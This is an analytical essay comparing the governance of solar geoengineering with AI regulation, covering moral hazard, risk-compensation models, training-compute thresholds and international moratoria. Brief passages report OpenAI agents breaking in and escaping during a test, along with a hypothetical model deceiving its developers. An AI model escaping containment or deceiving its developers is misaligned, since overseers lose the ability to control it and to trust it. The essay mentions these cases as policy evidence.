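The first premise was true when Crutzen relied on it in 2006, as global emissions had risen by almost 30 percent between 1990 and 2005. Gardiner worries that people in rich countries will examine the argument less carefully than they should. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so they can enjoy the benefits of emitting and leave most of the harm to later generations. They are likely to welcome any argument that makes this look responsible. He calls this "moral corruption", which means distorting moral discussion to serve oneself.

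This is a reason to check the argument carefully, but a convenient argument can still be sound. MacMartin complains that opponents of research would in effect let poor people die in heatwaves so that rich people stay worried enough to cut emissions. Corry answers that rich people already watch others die of poverty without doing much about it, and that research on cooling could itself lead to deaths if it delayed emissions cuts.

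The philosopher David Morrow suggests a way to settle such disputes in principle. If research leads governments to cut emissions less, that is bad only if their new mix of policies is worse than the one they would have chosen without the research. John Halstead applies Morrow's framework in *Climate change, geoengineering, and existential risk*, on the controversial assumption that preventing the worst catastrophes matters far more than anything else. Halstead finds it "extremely unclear" whether aerosol injection would weaken emissions cuts at all. He makes only a tentative case for research, which would at first deal mainly with governance and the risk of conflict between states. He also wants extensive efforts to protect emissions cuts.

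Bodansky and Parker are more confident that research is the best defence against moral hazard. Their main example is ocean iron fertilisation, a 1988 proposal to add iron to the sea so that algae would grow, absorb carbon dioxide and carry some of it down when they died. Critics objected to field tests for the same reasons critics now give against testing solar geoengineering. Scientists ran more than a dozen tests anyway. The results cast doubt on how well the method worked and raised concerns about side effects, and policymakers turned to other ways of removing carbon dioxide. Bodansky and Parker argue that without the tests, a government might have tried the method on a large scale in a crisis.

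This is a good example of research removing a false hope, but it did so because the results were bad. Good results would have been a proper test of the moral hazard argument, and Bodansky and Parker accept that aerosol injection might produce them. Together with the 2026 game, their example suggests that people rely less on a remedy when research finds faults in it, and more when it finds none.

### Alignment research as the remedy

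When the moral hazard argument is applied to AI, alignment research corresponds to geoengineering and restraint in building more capable models corresponds to emissions cuts. The argument holds that progress in alignment will make companies and governments less willing to slow down, and that this loss of restraint will do more harm than the progress prevents.

Part of the geoengineering argument does not apply to AI alignment. Critics can say that reflecting sunlight treats a symptom, because it leaves the carbon dioxide in the air, whereas successful alignment would remove a danger at its source, in the model itself. Alignment is more like making a car safer, which may lead its driver to go faster.

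In another respect, AI fits the insurers' definition better than geoengineering does. A company that trains a frontier model keeps the profit if all goes well but would bear only part of any harm. The public would bear the rest, as an insurer does, but without having agreed to.

The experiments on individuals provide little reassurance about AI. Some participants seem to have done more about emissions because they disliked the idea of spraying particles into the sky, and alignment research is unlikely to alarm anyone in that way. It may still cause alarm by finding faults, however. A finding that a model has deceived its developers, for example, gives people a reason to slow down.

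Gardiner's warning applies almost unchanged to AI. A company can accept that a coordinated slowdown would be best, observe that governments and competitors have failed to arrange one, and conclude that it should build dangerous models itself because it will be more careful than the others. The company may be right, but its decision to build the models is part of the failure it cites as justification.

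### Models of safety and performance

Robert Trager and four colleagues have worked out how companies might respond to a safety breakthrough. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains their model, in which each company chooses between safety and performance. A company that accepts more risk can expect a more capable product, provided no disaster happens first.

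Suppose researchers then find a cheap way to make models safer. A company could use it to lower risk while keeping performance the same, or to raise performance while keeping risk the same, which would help it beat its competitors. Economists call the second response risk compensation. Most companies would do some of both. Seat belts and bicycle helmets can also lead people to take more risks, but this usually cancels only part of the safety benefit. Competition could push AI companies to take enough extra risk to cancel all of it.

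The exception is a company that is already building the most capable model it can. It cannot respond to better safety by building a more capable model, so any improvement in safety lowers the risk. Oddly, this means small safety advances may do the most good among companies that care little about safety, because those companies were not holding back, whereas a fairly cautious company has more room to speed up.

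Safety research could raise the total risk in this model, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The model leaves out safety advances that also make higher performance achievable, as alignment research often does. Even companies at their performance limit might then offset some of the safety gain by increasing performance.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how the price of computing power affects the "safety tax", the performance that a company gives up when it spends on safety. A higher price makes companies safer only if extra spending raises performance faster than it raises safety, so a restriction that makes computing power scarce does not automatically help. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* adds an effect in the other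 direction: a developer with a more useful model can give up more of that usefulness for safety.

Fear of disaster may also restrain companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster. The firms can go on racing indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high enough. A safety advance could therefore restart a race by making it look survivable.

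All these models assume that companies weigh risk and reward fairly calmly, but people under pressure may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development, and found that those who fell behind turned to the unsafe option. If companies behave similarly, those that are behind will be the first to give up a safety method that reduces performance.

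### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that companies run ten powerful AI systems, each with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If research halved the risk from each system, companies would have to run about twenty of them to cancel the safety advance.

| Situation | Systems | Risk from each | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
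| After it, same use | 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| After it, use doubles | 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| After it, use triples | 30 | 0.5% | 14.0% |

If research halves the risk from each system, the total risk falls unless use at least doubles. Larger advances take more growth in use to cancel. If research removed 90 percent of the risk from each system, use would have to grow tenfold to cancel the gain, but if it removed only 20 percent, growth of a quarter would be enough. This agrees with Trager's model, in which competition most easily cancels small advances.

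Only growth caused by the research should count against the research. AI companies are expanding quickly for other reasons. If they would have gone from ten systems to thirty anyway, the chance of a catastrophe without the research would have been 26 percent, and the research still roughly halves that chance.

The example leaves out two complications. First, companies may respond to a safety advance by building more capable systems rather than more systems. If each new system is twice as dangerous as it would otherwise have been, the benefit disappears. Second, systems whose developers used the same alignment method may share a flaw. Their risks would then not be independent, so adding systems would raise the chance of a catastrophe less than the table suggests, though it could make the catastrophe worse.

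### What companies have done with safety advances

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known safety advance, has helped companies sell more capable products. Alignment researchers developed the method, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, to make AI systems act as people intend. It then became one of the methods that turned text predictors into popular chatbots. This fits the moral hazard argument, though the companies might have found another way to make their models useful.

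OpenAI's release of Astra behind stronger safeguards is harder to interpret. The safeguards made a risky release possible if the company would otherwise have held the model back, but if it would have released Astra anyway, they only made the release safer.

Some companies have also given up money for safety. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (a common shorthand for the chance of an AI catastrophe) cites Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department as a case of a cautious company refusing profitable work, and treats this as a reason for concern. If cautious companies take the costly precautions that safety research recommends while reckless ones ignore it, investment may move to the reckless ones, and the research could raise the total risk even if no one becomes complacent.

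The strength of this argument depends on how much companies must give up to make a model safe. Reckless companies have a strong reason to copy a safety method that also makes a model more useful, as they did with learning from human feedback. They are much less likely to copy one that makes a model slower or restricts what it can do. Research that reduces what companies must give up is therefore less open to this objection than research that only shows cautious companies how much more they ought to spend on safety.

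### Why forgoing the research costs more in AI

People who oppose geoengineering research can point to other ways of dealing with warming, such as cutting emissions, removing carbon dioxide from the air and adapting to the warming that remains. If AI development continues, there is no comparable alternative to alignment. Companies can monitor and confine their models, but OpenAI found in July that this gets harder as models become more capable. Unless development stops, giving up alignment research is therefore a greater loss than giving up geoengineering research.

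How much alignment research changes the overall risk of catastrophe depends on the chance of a halt in AI development. Suppose that continuing to build frontier models carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe without the research and a 10 percent risk with it, that a lasting halt carries no such risk, and that the research makes a halt less likely.

| Chance that development continues | Risk without research | Risk with research |
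|---|---|---|
| 70% without research, 90% with it | 14% | 9% |
| 20% without research, 50% with it | 4% | 5% |

In the first row, the research helps even though it considerably weakens restraint. If development already has a more than 50 percent chance of continuing, that chance cannot double, so a loss of restraint cannot cancel out a halving of the risk from continued development. In the second row, a halt was already likely, and the research does harm by making it less so. The first row is closer to the situation at the end of 2026, with no industry-wide pause in force and the companies committed to enormous spending. A pause meant to be temporary would also need alignment research to make the next models safe.

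Moral hazard remains a good reason not to let companies decide how to use each safety advance. Bodansky and Parker suggest letting governments act on solar geoengineering only if they also act on emissions. A similar rule for AI could set the highest acceptable risk in advance and prevent other limits from being relaxed just because safety methods had improved. In Trager's model, competitors cancel out a safety advance by using it to increase performance, and a limit on performance would prevent that.

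## Deciding what a restriction covers

A restriction on solar geoengineering would stop different people depending on whether it covered funding, patents, modelling, outdoor experiments or deployment. The proposed non-use agreement would cover several of these.

| Target | What a ban would stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding | Much university research | Companies and private donors |
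| Patents | Much of the profit from new particles | Sulphur dioxide, which anyone can buy |
| Modelling | The cheapest research, including research that finds faults | Anyone willing to spray without it |
| Outdoor experiments | Field tests of particles and sprayers | Laboratory work, and field tests with another stated purpose |
| Deployment | Use on a scale that changes the climate | Research and lobbying that might lead to it |

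Someone who rejects both the slippery slope and moral hazard arguments needs little more than a ban on deployment, because the earlier stages do hardly any physical harm. Accepting either argument means restricting some research too. Modelling is a poor thing to restrict first because it supplies most of the evidence about what could go wrong, so most of the dispute has been about outdoor experiments.

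### Parson and Keith's thresholds

In 2013 the law professor Edward Parson and the geoengineering researcher David Keith proposed regulating solar geoengineering experiments by size. They objected to regulating them by purpose because fish farms and single aircraft flights can disturb the environment more than a small experiment does, and because requiring special approval only for releases called geoengineering gives researchers a reason to call them something else.

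Parson and Keith measure size by radiative forcing, the change something makes to the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. Carbon dioxide has a positive forcing because it keeps heat in, and the Royal Society's 2.3 watts per square metre is an estimate of that forcing. Reflective particles have a negative forcing. Parson and Keith ignore the sign and average the forcing over the whole Earth and a full year.

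Parson explains the plan in Legal Planet's *Climate engineering*. It has three parts:

1. Governments interested in the research would begin informal talks through their funding agencies and regulators, without waiting for a treaty.
2. Scientists and governments would agree to a moratorium on anything with a forcing above 0.01 watts per square metre. This was about a hundredth of the forcing from human activities at the time, and about the smallest change that a decade of monitoring could detect.
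3. Research below a millionth of a watt per square metre could go ahead. It would still have to pass scientific review and obey existing environmental, health and safety laws. Researchers would also accept a few new rules, such as announcing their plans in a public register and not shopping around for the most lenient country.

Parson and Keith proposed nothing for experiments between the two thresholds, a range in which the forcing can vary by a factor of 10,000. They thought nobody was likely to try an experiment of that size soon.

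The eruption of Mount Pinatubo gives a rough way to convert these lines into tonnes of sulphur dioxide. It released about 15 million tonnes, and climate scientists put its forcing at about 3 watts per square metre in the year after the eruption, or 1 watt per square metre for every 5 million tonnes. At that rate, the lower line allows about 5 tonnes in a year and the upper line about 50,000. The true figures could easily be two or three times higher or lower, because the effect depends on the height and latitude of the release and on the size of the particles that form.

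In *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, O'Loughlin and Visioni imagine an experiment that releases 1,000 kilograms of sulphur dioxide over one of the poles.

| Sulphur dioxide | Approximate forcing, in watts per square metre | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilogram | 0.0000000002 | 5,000 times below the lower line |
| 0.1 tonnes (Make Sunsets' reported total) | 0.00000002 | 50 times below the lower line |
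| 1 tonne (O'Loughlin and Visioni's example) | 0.0000002 | A fifth of the lower line |
| 5 tonnes | 0.000001 | The lower line |
| 50,000 tonnes | 0.01 | The upper line |
| 15 million tonnes (Pinatubo) | 3 | 300 times above the upper line |

SCoPEx would have released a few kilograms of a different material, but it too would have been far below the lower line.

Averaging over the planet hides local effects. Suppose a ship brightened the clouds over a patch of sea 10 kilometres square, so that they reflected an extra 50 watts per square metre for a month. Averaged over the globe and a year, the extra reflection would be about 0.8 millionths of a watt per square metre. The experiment would count as small, although people underneath might well notice the dimmer light, and only existing environmental laws would protect them.

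### Hamilton's objection

Hamilton (2013), in *Geoengineering*, objects that the plan deals only with physical effects. Hamilton, an Australian professor of public ethics, thinks the main risks of the research are social and political and can't be measured in watts per square metre. He names two, lock-in and moral hazard. A handful of projects could together produce both even if each was below the lower line.

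Physical accumulation is easy to deal with. It would take about 10,000 releases of 5 tonnes each to reach the upper line, and governments could count every release towards a shared limit. Political effects don't add up this way, because the first experiment may matter more than the next hundred. SPICE and SCoPEx support Hamilton here, since both were far below the lower line and still met strong opposition.

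But a rule based on political effect would be very hard to write. Hamilton himself says that Crutzen's 2006 editorial "opened the floodgates" to research, though publishing it released nothing into the air. A regulator who tested for political effect would have to consider restricting publications.

Hamilton instead wants a transparent system of oversight before the research begins, in which developing countries can raise their concerns, because a technology is easiest to steer when it is new. He also argues that scientists are not entitled to do the research until there is some means of controlling deployment. Taken literally, this condition would postpone the research indefinitely, because no international body can reliably stop a large country from deploying the technology.

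### When a small experiment is worth doing

O'Loughlin, a philosopher, and Visioni, a climate scientist, would judge an experiment by what scientists could learn from it. They define a scientific experiment narrowly, as one whose main aim is to reduce a specific uncertainty in climate models. A test of how high an aircraft can fly is only a feasibility test, because it helps people plan a deployment but does not improve climate models. SPICE's hose test would probably count as a feasibility test too. Make Sunsets' balloon launches are neither experiments nor feasibility tests, because the company collects no data.

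To decide which uncertainties matter, O’Loughlin and Visioni start with a risk register. Scientists rank each uncertainty by how likely they are to be wrong about it and how bad the consequences would be. O'Loughlin and Visioni then consider three experiments:

- **Measuring how calcium carbonate or alumina reacts in the stratosphere.** Scientists know little about these reactions, and a mistake could mean serious damage to the ozone layer. The register favours this experiment, which is largely based on SCoPEx.
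- **Dropping sulphate into clouds over the sea.** This would show how particles falling out of the stratosphere affect the clouds below. The answer would change little, and scientists could get some of it by watching small volcanic eruptions, so the register counts against the experiment.
- **Releasing 1,000 kilograms of sulphur dioxide in three different ways.** This would show whether the gas spreads out properly behind an aircraft. The register favours it, on the assumption that earlier studies have found that the whole method depends on this detail.

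Besides ranking high, the experiment has to be rigorous, safe, useful and transparent. To be useful, it must produce results that climate modellers are likely to put into their models. For it to be transparent, its organisers must admit that it concerns geoengineering and talk to the communities affected.

The 1,000-kilogram release could meet all four criteria. In 2014, an Icelandic volcano released more than a hundred times as much within a few hours. Even so, O'Loughlin and Visioni expect many people to see such an experiment as a trial run for deployment.

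These criteria are better than a threshold at picking out experiments that deserve funding, but they do not resolve the opponents' objection. O'Loughlin and Visioni assume that geoengineering research as a whole is worth doing, which the opponents deny. O'Loughlin and Visioni quote a letter from the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann, who warn that even small trials could help develop a technology that someone else then deploys, and reply that the trials have a narrower scientific purpose. That may be so, but the scientists' purpose does not limit what other people do with the results.

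Their definition also depends on distinguishing feasibility tests from experiments, which can be hard. Testing whether a nozzle can spray salt particles of the right size is a feasibility test. But if the nozzle fails, modellers may have to change the particle size in their simulations, and O'Loughlin and Visioni accept that the test might then count as an experiment.

### What a restriction on AI could cover

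The main things a restriction on AI could cover are training runs, chips, capabilities research, internal use and release. Restricting release is the closest equivalent to a ban on geoengineering deployment, but the company can still use the model internally. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

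Anthropic's 14-day wait covers some internal use, by keeping a new model out of "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a dangerous level once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, whereas the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for a law would add 12 to 18 months. The wording also lets Anthropic use the new model for anything it does not regard as capabilities research.

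A broader approach is to restrict capabilities research itself, whether people or AI models carry it out. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into this research. In the paper's illustration, that share falls from 66 to 20 percent, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Companies might accept this restriction more easily because they would have more computing power to sell.

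| Target | Example | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Legal duties above a compute threshold | More efficient training |
| Chips | Krueger's proposal to end production of chips that can train models | Chips already in use |
| Capabilities research | Dean and Larsen's limit on computing power | Research under another name |
| Internal use | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Other internal work, and everything after the wait |
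| Release | Anthropic's pause on general release | Internal use |

### Training-compute thresholds

Lawmakers have mostly defined the most capable models by training compute, which is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training begins. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Both laws use these thresholds to decide which developers must assess and report risks, and neither forbids training a larger model.

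In October 2026 a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations was circulating in Congress. David Sacks said that Anthropic had written it and warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He puts leading frontier models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

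Anthropic's own figures are much lower. Kaplan disclosed on 4 December that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but still considers computing power extremely important. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the count includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replies there that "most" allows exceptions, and guesses that one of Anthropic's strongest models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

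The disclosure means that a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ can already miss models at or near the frontier, even without further improvements in algorithms. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said the July break-in by OpenAI's agents fell outside the rules because they relied on this number alone, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors' because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

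Parson and Keith could leave a wide gap between their two thresholds because nobody was working in it. In AI, the gap between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ probably contains many of the models people use every day, so a drafter cannot put off deciding how to treat it.

### How better algorithms erode a threshold

The best-known recent estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute and the quality of its algorithms:

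capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b measures how good the algorithms are. To estimate k, the researchers compared large and small models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family used a single training method, so differences in capability within a family should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives about 1.77, and raising e (about 2.718) to that power gives roughly 6. Each year, a developer could therefore reach the same capability with about a sixth of the compute needed the year before.

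At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ (10²⁶ ÷ 36) in two years, which is well below even the stricter threshold of 10²⁵.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until it falls below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
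| 50 times | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 × 10²² | 7 months |

Lowering the threshold tenfold therefore gains about 15 months at the central estimate. That estimate is very uncertain, since Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several other estimates of around three- or fourfold a year.

Computing power also gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.3 a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Combined with a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, this would reduce the cost of reaching a given capability about 61-fold in two years. A training run that costs $100 million now would then cost about $1.6 million, which many more companies could afford.

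The erosion may be slower than this. Ho and colleagues assume that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally, but many improvements help large runs more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which one technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. If real improvements follow this pattern, developers with little computing power will catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

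Algorithmic progress could also be faster. McCandlish expects it to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn from the output of stronger models and may need much less compute of their own.

Parson and Keith set a fixed threshold for geoengineering by its effect on sunlight, so a more reflective particle would reach the same threshold with fewer tonnes. Training compute is an input, more like the tonnes of particles than their effect on sunlight. The closest AI equivalent of this geoengineering threshold would be a limit on what a model can do.

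Such a limit would have to rely on tests, and developers can test a finished model only after they have trained it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. As Kaplan notes, pretraining loss gives an earlier forecast of a model's strength, though an incomplete one. A drafter could use the amount of compute to decide which training runs need advance notice, and tests during training to decide which runs may continue.

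Regulators would still have to keep lowering the compute threshold if the aim was to catch a particular dangerous capability wherever it appeared. At a sixfold yearly gain, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10²³ in two years, and it would then cover many small companies, as Sacks fears. A minimum company size would exempt most of them, but it would also exempt a small company that had built a dangerous model. It therefore suits a law meant to slow down the industry's leaders better than one meant to prevent anyone from acquiring a capability.

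### Exempting small experiments and safety research

Supporters of restrictions in both fields usually want some research to continue. In geoengineering, they usually exempt small-scale science, as the Convention on Biological Diversity's 2010 decision did. In AI, they usually exempt alignment and evaluation research. These exemptions work very differently, because people can measure how much sulphur dioxide an experiment releases, whereas "alignment" describes the research's purpose.

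Size separates geoengineering experiments from deployment very well. The largest experiment below Parson and Keith's lower threshold would have a forcing 10,000 times smaller than anything their moratorium would cover. But research that tests the climate effects and research that develops the equipment may both involve a few kilograms of material, so a size limit would do little for an opponent who mainly fears the second kind.

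Purpose is an even weaker guide in AI. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, list three requirements for a workable definition. Cutting back the activities it covers should slow AI progress considerably, the definition should still work when companies rename or rearrange their research to avoid it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it.

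The simplest definition that meets all three would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one, partly so that companies can put their remaining computing power into safety. They accept that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather restrict some harmless work than exempt work that speeds up AI progress. Dean and Larsen similarly would count any research that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Under their proposal, companies would publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the companies had classified as something else.

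Under this rule, reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably have counted as capabilities research from the start. The exemption would cover work such as monitoring for misuse, but it would exclude much of the alignment research that companies most want to do.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use very little computing power as negligible. This resembles Parson and Keith's lower threshold but is less justified, because a few kilograms of sulphur dioxide cannot grow into a larger release by themselves, whereas a good idea from a small AI experiment can improve every later training run. Davidson's point about scale is somewhat reassuring, since techniques that show little benefit in small experiments are harder to discover that way.

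Evaluation is easier to define by what researchers do. A rule could exempt tests that leave the model unchanged, as long as the results aren't used to train another model. An inspector could check both conditions without judging anyone's motives. The exemption should apply only to limits on capabilities research, not to security rules, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Parson and Keith likewise exempt small geoengineering experiments from the moratorium but not from environmental law.

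Alignment research that changes a model has no such clear boundary. If experts cannot agree on which projects qualify, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemption for safety work and counting all of it as capabilities research. In Dean and Larsen's example, alignment would then compete with capabilities research for 20 percent of a company's computing power, and a company in a race would have a reason to neglect alignment. A separate minimum for alignment would prevent that, but it would again require someone to decide what counts as alignment.

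## Choosing between a moratorium, a non-use agreement and supervised research

Governments have tried to restrict geoengineering through a nonbinding moratorium and a treaty amendment that would bind its parties but has never come into force. Since 2022, a group of academics has called for a non-use agreement instead. Most of the research continues under rules that researchers or their funders chose. The AI proposals of 2026 include a rough counterpart to each of these approaches.

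### The moratorium of 2010

In October 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) agreed on the closest thing there is to a worldwide moratorium on geoengineering. Every member of the United Nations except the United States has joined the convention. Under paragraph 8(w) of the parties' decision, no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and governments have properly considered the environmental, social, economic and cultural risks. The parties meant this to apply until the world had an effective system for controlling the technology. Their definition of geoengineering covers large-scale carbon dioxide removal as well as reflecting sunlight.

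The paragraph exempts small-scale scientific studies in a "controlled setting" if researchers need them to gather specific data and have thoroughly assessed the environmental effects beforehand. It sets no numerical limit for "small-scale", and people still dispute what counts as a controlled setting. A strict reading allows only laboratory studies, so every outdoor experiment goes against the decision. A looser reading would exempt SCoPEx, whose team wanted to release a few kilograms of chalk to answer a specific question.

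The decision has little legal force. According to the text in the CBD's *Climate Change and Biodiversity*, the parties only invited governments, "according to national circumstances and priorities", to "consider the guidance below". A government could consider the guidance and then ignore it without breaking a promise, which is why campaigners usually call the decision a de facto moratorium.

The CBD parties have returned to the subject several times without making the text binding. In 2012, they noted "no common understanding" on the best place for a global control system, and asked governments to report how they had acted on the 2010 guidance. Very few did, as the parties acknowledged in the 2016 decision reproduced in InforMEA's *climate related geoengineering*, part of a United Nations database on environmental treaties. In the same decision they called for more research into the effects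 of geoengineering, so the parties behind the moratorium did not want all study to stop.

In 2024, in Cali, Colombia, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) reaffirmed the moratorium by consensus and urged governments to carry it out. ETC Group, a campaign organisation, counts this as going further than the 2010 decision, although Saudi Arabia blocked stronger wording (*CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium*, 2024). Campaigners asked for more at a preparatory meeting in Panama a year later, but Fernández Pradel (*CBD*, 2025) reports that governments merely recalled the earlier decisions in a preamble. The next full conference, in Yerevan, Armenia, ended on 31 October 2026 with nearly 50 decisions. The CBD's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway* (2026) lists scientific topics from protected areas to synthetic biology, but not geoengineering. Governments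 therefore still seem to be working from the 2010 wording.

The moratorium's effect is hard to judge. No CBD party has deployed solar geoengineering, but neither has the United States, which never joined. The evidence is clearer for ocean iron fertilisation, which the parties had already tried to stop in 2008. Canada's membership of the convention did not prevent a company owned by a Haida village from spreading about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific off the Canadian coast in 2012. The company hoped to revive the salmon catch and sell carbon credits.

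### The London Protocol amendment

That release helped persuade governments to try a binding rule. In October 2013, the parties to the 1996 London Protocol, which restricts the dumping of waste at sea, adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering. Under the amendment, a country may not allow anyone to put material into the sea for a listed activity unless the activity qualifies for a permit. So far the list contains only ocean fertilisation, and only legitimate scientific research can get a permit. Regulators would have to check, among other things, that nobody profits directly from the experiment.

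The parties could add other methods to the list later. They have been considering marine cloud brightening and reflective materials on the sea surface, and in 2023 they said such activities should be deferred unless they were legitimate research. Stratospheric aerosol injection would remain outside the amendment because it releases particles into the air.

The amendment is better drafted than the CBD decision because it names the activity it covers, specifies who must give permission, and allows other activities to be added. But it comes into force only when two-thirds of the protocol's fifty-odd parties, about 36 countries, accept it. By 2024 only six had done so: Britain, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway. At that rate, the remaining 30 or so acceptances would take about another 50 years.

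Negotiators agreed on a text in both 2010 and 2013, despite critics' claim that governments will never manage to negotiate a moratorium. But the negotiators got consensus in 2010 by asking for very little, and when they asked for more in 2013, most governments never ratified the amendment. Most of the governments that held back had no plans to fertilise the ocean, so lack of interest probably explains more of the delay than opposition does. A binding rule needs someone in each government who cares enough to get it through the legislature.

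### The non-use agreement

Frank Biermann, a political scientist at Utrecht University, and colleagues proposed an international non-use agreement in 2022. They argued that scientists cannot know the regional risks well enough, that the prospect of cooling weakens emissions cuts, and that no existing institution can control such a technology fairly. The last argument makes the proposal more than a moratorium, because better science could satisfy the CBD's condition about evidence but would not give small countries a say over the planet's temperature.

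The initiative's current version of the proposal appears in Wewerinke-Singh, Bruggink, Ruddigkeit and colleagues (2026), *Precaution Means Non-Use*. Governments would commit themselves to five measures:

1. They would not pay for the technology's development.
2. They would allow no outdoor experiments.
3. They would grant no patents.
4. They would not deploy the technology even if someone else had developed it.
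5. They would not support making it an accepted policy option in international bodies.

A country could adopt most of the measures in a non-use agreement alone, so the agreement could start with a small group of willing governments. More than 600 academics have backed the proposal. Africa's environment ministers called for a non-use mechanism in 2023 and have since rejected solar geoengineering again. Mexico announced a ban on experiments in January 2023, after Make Sunsets had released balloons there. But no group of governments has begun to negotiate the agreement.

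Opponents say the agreement would in effect ban the research. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues reply that it leaves climate and atmospheric science alone and covers only the steps that turn research into a usable technology. The reply is fair for basic science, since a study of how sulphur particles form after an eruption could continue however its results were later used. It is less convincing for research on geoengineering itself. A climate modeller who compares injection at two latitudes is studying the atmosphere and also improving a design, and a public funder that had promised not to pay for development would probably refuse to fund the work to be safe. Biermann and colleagues also asked governments in 2022 to object to treating solar geoengineering as a policy option in assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments could then find it harder to learn what the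 remaining research had found.

Another weakness is that the measures mainly bind governments. Private donors and investors could still pay for laboratory work, and the company Stardust has raised more than any government has committed. The bans on patents and outdoor tests would hurt such a company badly in the countries that joined, but the effect would depend on which countries did.

### Failed talks at the United Nations

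Governments at the United Nations Environment Assembly have twice failed to agree on geoengineering measures much milder than a ban. In 2019 Switzerland and several other countries proposed that the United Nations Environment Programme assess the technologies and how to govern them. The United States and Saudi Arabia were the main opponents, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal.

Switzerland tried again in 2024, at first proposing an expert group. This time much of the resistance came from African, Pacific and Latin American governments, which feared the group would make the technology respectable. Several wanted a text that pointed towards non-use, which other governments would not accept. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues credit the Pacific island states with preventing a "permissive" resolution.

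A modest request for information failed twice, once largely because powerful countries did not want geoengineering restricted and once largely because vulnerable countries did not want it encouraged. Someone drafting an AI agreement should expect both kinds of opposition. One government may see a proposal for a neutral expert panel as the first step towards a ban, while another may see it as the first step towards approval.

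### The argument over UNEP's working paper

On 12 May 2026 UNEP published a working paper whose main finding was that solar geoengineering is not "a viable climate response". UNEP also treated expanded research, including outdoor experiments, as a suitable way to address the uncertainties. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues welcomed the finding but attacked UNEP's position on research.

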